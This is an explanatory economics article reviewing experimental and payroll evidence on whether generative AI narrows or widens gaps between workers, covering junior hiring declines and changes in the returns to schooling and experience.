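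Comparing changes in pay and employment within an occupation provides a sharper test. If AI raises or lowers demand for an occupation's workers, both should move in the same direction as demand. If it changes how many people can do the job, they should move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson give two examples from before generative AI. Proofreaders lost some of their simpler tasks, and between 1980 and 2018 their numbers fell by 60 percent while their pay rose by 44 percent, compared with 20 percent for other workers. Satellite navigation meant that taxi drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets. Their numbers more than doubled between 2000 and 2018, and their pay fell slightly behind other workers'. However, ride-hailing apps also brought in new drivers and customers, so navigation was not the only cause.

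Althoff and Reichardt predict that generative AI will raise employment most, and lower average pay most, among architects and engineers. A study by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026), summarized by Steele and Cruz, tests the opposite case, in which AI can do a job's lower-skill tasks. Using job advertisements from 39 countries, it found slightly higher wages in such jobs in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. The expertise theory predicts this, but a full test would also need to check whether employment in those jobs grew more slowly.

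Average pay can mislead, because it changes when the mix of workers changes. Suppose a firm employs four junior lawyers at $100,000 and one senior lawyer at $250,000, an average of $130,000. If it lays off two juniors, the average rises to $150,000, although nobody has had a raise. Average pay has risen while employment has fallen, which is a pattern the expertise theory predicts, but here it results from lower demand for lawyers and a change in who is employed. Researchers can avoid this mistake by following the same people over time, as Danieli did.

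Ripple effects can also hide a loss of demand. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* points out that they are strongest where people can change occupations easily. In those cases, an occupation could lose many jobs with little change in its relative pay, so the test works best where changing jobs is slow.

Changes in wage gaps between people in the same job would help separate simplification from other effects. The gaps should narrow if AI makes tasks easier or replaces the skill that distinguished the best workers, and widen if it helps the most skilled workers most. Basic displacement models treat everyone in a group alike, so they predict no change, although lost rents can also narrow the gaps.

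Researchers need to define "the same job" narrowly for this test. AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak first-year lawyers while widening the gap between first-years and partners. It may not change first-years' pay, since many large law firms pay associates with the same seniority the same salary. A smaller difference in ability would instead affect whom those firms hire and promote.

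## Experiments on who gains most from using AI

To test whether AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers in the same job, researchers give an AI tool to some people and not to others, then compare the results. In most of these experiments, the people who did worst without AI gained most from it, which is the opposite of what skill bias predicts.

### The first experiments

The best-known early study, *Generative AI at work* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant that read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. On average, they resolved 15 percent more problems an hour with the assistant. Less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more. The most experienced became only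 slightly faster, and Lichtinger notes that the quality of their work fell a little.

Weaker performers also gained the most in experiments on professional work. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave writing tasks to 453 professionals with college degrees. ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40 percent and raised the quality of their work by 18 percent, and the weaker writers benefited most. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Quality rose by about 43 percent for consultants who started in the bottom half and by 17 percent for those in the top half. With gains of that size, if the stronger consultants had started with a 50 percent lead in quality, it would have shrunk to about 23 percent.

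Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did improve quality, the least skilled students gained most.

These results are dated because the studies used AI models from 2023 or earlier, and current models can do far more. The studies also provide little evidence about the college premium, because the participants in each had already been hired for the same job or had a similar education. Few consultants at a consulting firm, for example, have only a high school education.

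### People with different educations doing the same task

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided this problem by recruiting people outside firms. Their online experiment tested 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025. The less educated group had finished high school, and some had completed less than half of a degree or similar course. Everyone in the more educated group had completed more than half of one, and 71 percent had finished it.

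Participants received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to read a short report containing text, a chart and a table, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. The task required no specialist knowledge. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. The best replies earned gift cards worth about $18.

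The table shows average scores on the task and on follow-up questions that everyone answered without AI. The scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary, and zero is the average for less educated people who never had the assistant.

| Group | Task, without AI | Task, with AI | Follow-up, never had AI | Follow-up, had AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 0 | 0.17 |
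| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people on the task. If scores follow a bell curve, the average more educated person outscored about 71 percent of less educated people when neither group had AI. When both had it, that fell to about 55 percent. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The share who found the cause of the problem rose from 50 to 84 percent among less educated people and from 65 to 88 percent among more educated people.

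The three-quarters figure is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the narrowing runs from 0.17 to 0.65 standard deviations, or from about a third of the original gap to slightly more than all of it. The experiment also probably understates how much AI raised scores, because 13 percent of the people assigned to work without it seem to have used it anyway.

An AI model graded the replies, which could have favoured AI-written text. But two economics students graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI, and their marks correlated with the model's at more than 0.9. Any fixed marking scheme may still reward the kind of answer that AI writes well. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 students at Bocconi University in Milan, in which ChatGPT raised scores on a business case by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Training in causal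 reasoning made students' ideas more varied but slightly lowered their scores.

The choice of task also affects the results. Cruces and colleagues designed their task to be hard for less educated people but still possible without AI. They cite a British experiment by Matthias Haslberger and colleagues in which people with different levels of education did equally well without AI, so there was no gap for AI to close.

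Chat records help explain why the gap narrowed. Both groups sent about three messages on average, and about two-thirds of users asked the assistant to write the reply. In 64 percent of cases, users pasted its full text into their answer. Less educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to do this, while more educated users gave more detailed instructions and more often combined the assistant's text with their own. Scores therefore converged partly because many people in both groups submitted the same assistant's work. This still helps someone who has to answer an email, but it is close to automation, and an employer might question whether a person is needed to paste the text.

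### When the AI is taken away

Immediately after the task, participants had to explain the cause of the problem to the boss in their own words and answer two multiple-choice questions. People who had used AI did no worse on these follow-up questions than those who had not. Among the less educated, AI users did slightly better than non-users, by 0.17 standard deviations, but most of the gap between the education groups returned. The gap was 0.20 standard deviations among people who had used AI and 0.30 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

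The small gain may reflect memory rather than a new skill. People answered questions about a problem they had just seen, and those who had the assistant were more likely to have read a correct diagnosis. The gain came entirely from the question about the cause, where remembering the diagnosis would help. Cruces and colleagues therefore call it "carry-over" rather than learning.

They also grouped participants with AI access by how much help they requested and how long they spent on the task. Among those who asked for a lot of help, fast and slow workers wrote equally good replies, but on the follow-up questions the slow workers scored 0.73 and the fast ones only 0.07. People who spent a long time and asked for little help scored 0.49. People could therefore use AI heavily and still understand the problem if they also spent time on it. But nobody assigned participants to work quickly or slowly,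 and the slower ones may simply have been more conscientious.

Other experiments have found that people do worse on their own after using AI instead of working through a problem. Cruces and colleagues cite three, including one on high school mathematics by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues. People also can't gain or lose much skill in a few minutes with an assistant, so studies that last months are more informative.

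### A three-month experiment with patent lawyers

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Patent drafting suits this kind of study because a patent's wording determines what it protects, and other lawyers can judge the result. The researchers randomly gave 90 lawyers an AI writing tool from Google Labs, which could rewrite passages, add text and criticize a draft. The other 43 worked without it. Lawyers from a separate firm graded the test tasks without knowing who had used AI. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes the design in detail.

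The lawyers with AI wrote drafts that were 0.34 standard deviations better on a test after 10 days, and 0.38 better after 90 days. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior ones, as in the earlier experiments.

Then both groups had to correct a patent draft full of errors without AI. The lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average, according to The Signal. The gain was 0.45 for senior lawyers, while juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors who had used AI had more strong scores and more weak ones than juniors who hadn't. Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only lawyers who already understood the work improved their own skills (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is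 a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

If this is right, AI could narrow the gaps in what people produce today while widening the gaps in what they can do without it. For example, a junior lawyer's draft would look more like a partner's, but the junior lawyer would be no better at checking a draft.

The evidence about juniors is very limited, though. Only 24 juniors completed the test without AI, and only seven of them had never had the tool. If juniors' scores vary about as much as everyone else's, the margin of error on a comparison of 17 people with seven is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The juniors' true gain could be as large as the seniors' 0.45, or they could have lost substantially. Comparing how widely the scores vary is no more reliable with so few people. The average gain across all lawyers comes from a larger sample and is better evidence that three months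 of using AI did not erode their skills.

The plan registered in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) allowed for up to 350 participants. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that only 133 started and 91 completed everything. The dropout rate was similar with and without AI, which makes it less likely that dropouts biased the results. Google made the tool, paid for the research and employs all six of Autor's co-authors, and the participating firms draft patents for Google.

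A trial with law students was more encouraging for beginners. Students who used AI early in a piece of legal work did better later, even after losing access to AI, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, who has run several such trials. Law students know less than junior patent lawyers, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only experienced people learn from using AI. When people use AI may matter as much as how experienced they are.

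### Studies in which stronger performers gained more

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, list ten studies of how AI affects gaps in performance. Seven found that AI narrowed the gaps. The other three, on investment analysis, running a business and debating, found that it widened them.

In the business study, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser. According to Cruces and colleagues, average revenue and profits did not change detectably, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Antonio Roldán found that in a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger competitors more. Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?* concludes that AI favours high performers when the work involves complex interactions with other people.

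Who gains most may depend on how much the user has to add to the AI's output. A support agent can paste in a suggested reply, and Cruces's participants could paste in a whole email. A debater, however, has to choose between arguments and respond to an opponent. An entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business, and bad advice can do harm if the entrepreneur can't recognize it.

Knowledge of the subject also mattered in a Harvard study of 78 employees at IG Group, a trading firm. They wrote articles about investments. Twelve of them did this regularly in their jobs, while the others worked in marketing or technology. AI reduced writing time by 75 percent, but the people who knew the subject still wrote better articles, according to *Harvard Study*, a news summary. AI therefore didn't close the gap, though this result doesn't show that AI widened it.

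Studies of software developers conflict on whether AI helps beginners or experienced developers more. In experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and less experienced developers gained more, as MIT Sloan also reports. Simone Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used records of more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among experienced ones, with little sign of benefit for beginners. The experiments isolate the effect of AI better, because the developers in the records chose whether to use it. But the records cover people using AI however they like, which may be closer to normal work.

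*Who the Agent Rewards* (2026) argues that the AI assistants of 2023 narrowed gaps between workers, while the agents of 2026, which carry out long pieces of work by themselves, do more for people who understand the problem. Its evidence includes Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. An agent that works for an hour on a badly chosen goal wastes more effort than an assistant that suggests one bad sentence, so choosing the goal has plausibly become more important. But comparing sessions doesn't show how novices and experts would have done with the same work, and experts may bring the agent problems that are easier to specify. Experiments that randomly assign current agents to people with different levels of skill would be a better test.

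### How better AI can widen the gap again

Benzell and Myers offer a more general reason why results differ. In their model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers use AI for a task only if it is better at that task than they are. A simple version with two tasks has the equation

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

where AI's ability replaces the worker's skill at any task it takes over. Consider two consultants who each do research and negotiate with clients. The stronger one has a skill of 9 at research and 16 at negotiation, and produces √(9 × 16) = 12. The weaker one has skills of 4 and 9, and produces 6. The table shows what happens as AI gets better at research but still can't negotiate.

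| AI's ability at research | Weaker consultant's output | Stronger consultant's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 64 | 24 | 32 | 8 | 1.33 |

At first, the AI is no better at research than the stronger consultant, so only the weaker one benefits, and the gap in their output halves. Once the AI is better at research than both, both use it and they differ only in negotiation. Better research then adds more to the output of the better negotiator, and the gap eventually becomes larger than it was without AI. The same experiment would therefore suggest that AI reduces inequality if it used the AI in the second row, and that AI increases inequality if it used the AI in the last row.

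The ratio, however, never rises again in this example. This matters because the college premium and the 90:10 ratio are both ratios. But the result depends on the formula's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, so that good research makes up less for poor negotiation, the ratio also falls and then rises. It starts at 2.08, falls to 1.28 when AI's ability is 9 and climbs back to 1.62 when it is 64. Whether AI eventually widens proportional gaps therefore depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit what workers can produce.

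The results change if people who are good at one task are bad at the other. Suppose one consultant has a skill of 16 at research and 4 at negotiation, and so produces 8, while another has a skill of 4 at research and 9 at negotiation, and so produces 6. AI that does research at a level of 16 leaves the first consultant's output at 8 but raises the second's to 12, so the second now produces more than the first. AI that negotiates at a level of 9 raises the first consultant's output to 12 and leaves the second's at 6. A researcher who measured only the size of the gap could miss that the consultants had changed places in the first case.

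In the general population, people who are good at one kind of mental work are usually good at others. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematical and verbal test scores of 1,618 American workers. This may be why most early experiments found that AI narrowed the gaps between workers, since it was then better than the weakest but not the strongest. Within a single firm, the correlation may be lower or even negative. Someone who is excellent at everything can usually get a better job elsewhere, so colleagues at the same level often have different strengths. The same AI could therefore narrow gaps in a national sample and widen them in one office.

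In the 2026 version of their paper, Benzell and Myers report that inequality first falls and then rises in many of the cases they study. In their model, the gap between the two workers disappears if AI surpasses both of them at every task. But then neither worker's skill contributes anything, so an employer would have little reason to pay for it. The model also assumes that people know when AI is better than they are, but the Kenyan results suggest that they often don't.

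### Why narrower gaps in performance need not mean narrower gaps in pay

Most of these experiments support the limited claim that AI has a low-skill bias within a task. When people do the same work with the same tool, the less skilled ones usually gain more, especially if they can use the AI's answer with little change. This fits Althoff and Reichardt's account of simplification and is good evidence against the idea that AI always helps skilled people most.

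Experiments on who gains most from using AI don't settle what happens to inequality, because people in different jobs do different tasks. Lichtinger and Hosseini make this objection to all of these experiments, including the one by Cruces and colleagues. Suppose a strong lawyer produces $100 of work an hour, a weak lawyer $80 and a cleaner $30. AI raises the strong lawyer's output to $110 and the weak lawyer's to $100, but does nothing for the cleaner. The strong lawyer's lead over the weak one shrinks from 25 to 10 percent, but the average lawyer goes from producing 3 times as much as the cleaner to 3.5 times. If pay follows output, inequality falls among lawyers and rises between lawyers and cleaners. An experiment that gave all three people the same task would not detect that rise.

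Their other objection is that no job can disappear in these experiments. The researchers give people a tool and measure their work, so they can't observe whether an employer would stop hiring them. In a hypothetical call centre, five new agents each resolve two problems an hour and five experienced agents each resolve three, for a total of 25. AI makes the new agents 30 percent faster and leaves the others unchanged. The experienced agents' lead falls from 50 percent to 15 percent, and the team can now resolve 28 problems an hour. If customers still have only 25 problems an hour, the firm can dismiss one of the new agents. An experiment would record a large gain for new agents as a group, although one of them would have lost their job. Some evidence suggests that firms using AI have hired fewer junior workers, which would be consistent with this.

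The experiments also don't let people choose whether to use AI. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) points out that the effect on a whole population depends on many individual choices, and outside experiments, better-educated people use AI more. In the Argentine experiment, if only the more educated group had received the assistant, the gap on the task would have grown from 0.55 to 1.38 standard deviations instead of shrinking to 0.14. By the same estimates, AI narrows the average gap only if less educated people are at least two-thirds as likely as more educated people to have access to it.

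Even if everyone keeps their job and uses the same AI, weaker workers may not get a raise when they catch up with stronger ones. Their employer could instead pay the stronger workers less, since it no longer needs their skill as much. When anyone can write a good report, clients may also pay less for reports and more for whatever is still scarce, such as private data and a trusted name, which usually belong to the firm.

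## Employment and wages since generative AI arrived

Experiments measure AI's effect on workers' output, but not employers' decisions about hiring and pay. Payroll, tax and survey records since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 give some early evidence about those decisions. In the United States, firms have hired fewer inexperienced workers in jobs exposed to AI. The evidence that education has lost value is weaker, and researchers still disagree about how much of either change AI has caused.

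### Education and experience as separate skills

Employers pay for experience as well as education. Economists usually use a wage equation to estimate how much more people earn for each additional year of education (the return to schooling) and for each additional year since leaving school (the return to experience).

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) estimates the returns to schooling and experience in American occupations that are highly exposed to AI. Before ChatGPT, each year of schooling raised pay by 7.5 log points, so a four-year degree added about 30 log points. A worker with 25 years' experience earned about 27 log points more than one with five years. Someone with 25 years' experience and no degree therefore earned almost as much as a graduate with five years' experience.

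Education and experience are both measures of skill, and a person can rank high on one and low on the other. Surveys rarely record work histories, so researchers usually estimate experience as age minus years of schooling minus six. By this formula, a newly qualified lawyer aged 25 with 19 years of schooling has no experience. If AI replaces that lawyer, it replaces someone who is among the most educated and least experienced people in the workforce.

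In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) call a technology "seniority-biased" when it lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones. This bias can occur within a single profession, among people with the same degree.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure to language models. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, while in the other three it grew by about 10 percent. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown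 at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. People under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. Firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, both in exposed jobs and elsewhere.

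The type of AI use also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by the shares of related Claude use that Anthropic classes as automation and as augmentation. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less where the automation share was one standard deviation higher. The augmentation share had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where that share was higher. One would expect this pattern if AI does junior work and assists senior workers.

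Base pay has changed much less than employment. Starting pay for young recruits shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and employers may take years to adjust salaries.

The 19 percent figure may not apply to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey gap is within the margin of error. The two sources closely match in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of over 20 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the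 survey shows that young people in exposed jobs did better than others. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of the difference.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Exposed occupations could be shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead. They used résumés, mostly from LinkedIn, of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up under 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

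From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted generative AI as at other firms. Junior employment at adopters then fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms over six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger find a similar result when they compare juniors with seniors in the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as falling sales. As in the ADP data, junior employment fell mainly because hiring slowed.

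Job advertisements provide more direct evidence of displacement. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. Experiments suggest that AI helps novices do harder work, but there was no sign that these firms gave juniors tasks that seniors usually did.

The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If firms expected too much of AI, hiring could recover. But when Hosseini and Lichtinger lined up firms by the date each first advertised for an AI specialist, they found no decline in junior employment over the previous eight quarters. Firms that cut hiring in anticipation should have done so before advertising,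 unless they started doing both at about the same time.

Danish records show much smaller effects. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, law and customer support. They ran the survey at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked the answers to official data on pay and hours. AI chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT. Two years after its release, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects of more than 2 percent on earnings or hours, and they found no effect even among daily users.

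Chatbot users changed occupation more often, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. This could mean that AI helps people enter better-paid work, but people often change occupation because they have already found a better-paid job.

Early-career employment also fell in several exposed Danish occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. Young workers' share of employment in the 11 occupations studied fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could account for at most 0.14 points of this, which they call small, although it is nearly a quarter of the fall.

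The Danish and American results may differ because the studies define adoption differently. About 43 percent of the Danish workplaces encouraged chatbot use, which takes much less commitment than recruiting a specialist to change how a firm works. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents were common. If firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, those without chatbots might have cut it too, so comparing them with firms that had chatbots would not show the effect.

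### Sweden, Norway and Finland

Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, found a similar age pattern when they compared jobs within the same employer, using records covering all Swedish employees. By early 2025, employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen relative to less exposed occupations by 5.5 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 and by 4.9 percent among those aged 26 to 30, but had risen by 1.3 percent among workers over 50. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already on different trends before ChatGPT, which weakens the result, although for young workers the earlier trend ran in the opposite direction. Swedish law also protects long-serving employees, so firms may cut junior jobs first whatever the reason for the cuts.

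*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector employees in Norway up to February 2026. Employment had grown by 0.1 percent since October 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3 percent in the least exposed. The paper finds some decline among young software developers, but no detectable decline across all exposed occupations. The estimate is imprecise, and the youngest group covers ages 21 to 30, which could hide a decline limited to people under 26.

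Hernæs and Kostøl also cite Finnish studies by Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen, who found no effect on young workers even when using the ADP study's method. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found small losses concentrated in junior and well-paid jobs. The decline in junior employment therefore extends beyond the United States, but it is smaller or absent in the Nordic data. Nordic countries use AI heavily, so slow adoption is unlikely to explain the difference.

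### Other explanations for weak junior hiring

Central banks began raising interest rates several months before ChatGPT appeared. Sweden's did so in April 2022, and Lodefalk and colleagues used the gap to separate the effects of the two events in data on 4.6 million job advertisements. After the rate rise, advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell by about 13 log points relative to others. They fell by another 6 after ChatGPT, but this second fall could be due to chance. Interest rates therefore seem to explain the fall in advertisements better than AI does, although more of the fall comes after ChatGPT when exposure is measured differently. The fall in young people's employment came later and accelerated in 2024.

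*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that interest rates don't explain why entry-level hiring in the United States fell disproportionately. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap between exposed and unexposed young workers also kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths changes after controlling for other differences between occupations.

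| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

The measure of sensitivity to interest rates predates 2020 and works best for industries that produce goods, so it may miss effects on office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the interest-rate explanation in their data and found that junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI didn't respond unusually to unexpected rate changes.

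Firms may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, especially in technology. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022, the fall had reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 points took relative employment well below where it started, which is hard to explain by over-hiring alone. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the results.

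Remote work is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that it explains much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring, perhaps because new staff are harder to train remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method closely but didn't get the same result in the payroll data. The two groups use different records and define "junior" differently, so the disagreement is unresolved.

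Accounting for the share of workers with degrees weakens the case for AI the most. It halves the gap, and the remaining estimate could be zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because exposed jobs employ so many graduates, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35 percent graduates.

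But the decline extends beyond graduate jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young people also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. This gap has kept growing and is widest where people use AI to automate tasks, so AI probably explains part of the weakness in junior hiring, though how much is still unknown.

### Changes in the returns to schooling and experience

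Levy Yeyati and colleagues looked for changes in pay in about 656,000 responses to the US Current Population Survey from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, such as lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters. Their exposure measure predates ChatGPT.

The return to a year of schooling fell from 7.5 to 6.9 log points in the exposed occupations and stayed at 1.7 in the others. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.55 log points per year of schooling, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.2 to 0.9, or about 2 log points for a four-year degree. Even if this effect applied to every occupation, it would account for less than half of the 5-point fall in the college premium since 2022 that Azar and his co-authors report.

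In exposed occupations, the return to an additional year of experience rose by 0.26 log points (standard error 0.10) for workers with three years' experience and fell by 0.12 log points (standard error 0.04) for those with 25. The estimated change is zero at 18.1 years (standard error 2.1).

After 18 years of experience, each additional year adds less to pay than it used to, but earlier gains remain. Added up from the start of a career, the changes amount to a gain of about 2.8 log points for a worker with 18 years' experience, relative to a new entrant with the same education, and about 2.4 for a worker with 25 years.

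Levy Yeyati and colleagues also estimate that a graduate with 15 years' experience who worked in an exposed occupation earned 3.2 log points less than expected. Together with their other estimates, this figure gives a rough idea of how pay changed for other workers in these jobs.

| Years of schooling | New entrant | 15 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| 16 | −5.9 | −3.2 |

New graduates lose the most because their main skill has fallen in value and they have yet to gain the one that has become more valuable. However, the estimates for new entrants depend heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to the data, and the payroll records show no such fall in young recruits' starting pay.

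### Why schooling might lose value while experience gains

To explain these changes, Levy Yeyati and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from knowledge that comes only with practice. In a simple version of their model, the return to a year of schooling is

r = λ × θ × h

where λ is the proportional increase in codified knowledge from a year of schooling, θ is the weight of codified knowledge in production, and h is the share of it that the worker supplies instead of AI. If workers used to supply all of it, and θ hasn't changed, the return falls from 7.5 to 6.9 once AI supplies about 7 percent. Educated workers may be as productive as before, or more so, but they have less of an advantage over people who can get the same knowledge from a machine.

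The model assumes that practical knowledge becomes more valuable when codified knowledge is plentiful. A lawyer who has handled many negotiations, for example, can make better use of an AI system's list of precedents. People gain practical knowledge fastest at the start of a career, so the return to experience rises most then. Later experience is more likely to include routines tied to older technology, which can lose value.

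### How reliable the wage estimates are

The schooling estimate depends on how researchers treat the best-paid workers. The Census Bureau masks very high earnings in the survey, which affects 11.5 percent of workers in the exposed occupations and 0.7 percent in the others. Until March 2023, it recorded weekly pay above $2,884.61 as that amount. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, it began recording an average for top earners instead. The recorded pay of many graduates in exposed jobs therefore jumped for a reason unrelated to AI.

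Levy Yeyati and colleagues use only a lower bound for these wages and assume that the logarithm of pay follows a bell curve. The table shows how their results change under other choices.

| Method | Schooling | Experience, at 3 years | Experience, at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −0.55 | +0.26 | −0.12 |
| Old pay limit applied to all years | −0.53 | +0.25 | −0.12 |
| New recorded averages taken at face value | −0.09 | Similar | Similar |
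| Separate earlier returns for each occupation | −0.58 | +0.26 | −0.11 |
| Exposure to language models instead | −0.42 | Much weaker | Still negative |

Using the averages as reported almost eliminates the schooling effect, but it gives every top earner in a given month the same wage, which hides any differences due to education. Applying the old limit throughout is a fairer test. Even so, a working paper by Absawy (2026), which also combines this survey with AI exposure, found that the education premium rose. Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue that the new way of recording high pay can inflate the premium. They are probably right that it matters, but the disagreement shows how much the results depend on earnings that the survey doesn't show.

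The schooling effect also appeared surprisingly fast. It was 0.91 log points in the first year after ChatGPT, larger than the average since. The return to schooling also fell by a similar amount in a comparison between the two least exposed quarters, where AI should have had little effect. The main comparison is more credible, because the gap between the most and least exposed quarters was stable before ChatGPT, while the gap between the two least exposed quarters was already narrowing. But the similar fall between the two least exposed quarters shows that other forces can produce the same result.

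The evidence on experience is more consistent across methods for treating high pay, but less consistent across measures of exposure. The late-career fall is the least certain part, because there are signs it began before ChatGPT, and more flexible curves place it nearer 30 years of experience than 18. The wage data suggest that, in exposed jobs, education has lost a little value and early experience has gained some, but neither change is well established.

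### Why the college premium can miss a fall in junior hiring

The college premium leaves out graduates who can't find work. The latest official ratio, 1.76, also covers only workers aged 25 and over, so it excludes most of the young people in the ADP study.

Fewer junior jobs can raise the graduate wage premium. Suppose 8 percent of employed graduates are under 26 and earn 60 percent of the average graduate's pay. If firms employ 19 percent fewer of them, average graduate pay rises by about 0.6 percent and a premium of 1.76 becomes 1.77. Researchers who hold the mix of ages constant remove this effect, but they then find no change in the premium.

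If firms instead cut young graduates' pay by 10 percent, average graduate pay would fall by only about 0.5 percent. The graduate pay premium could also stay the same because AI reduces demand for young people without degrees, as the payroll data suggest it may.

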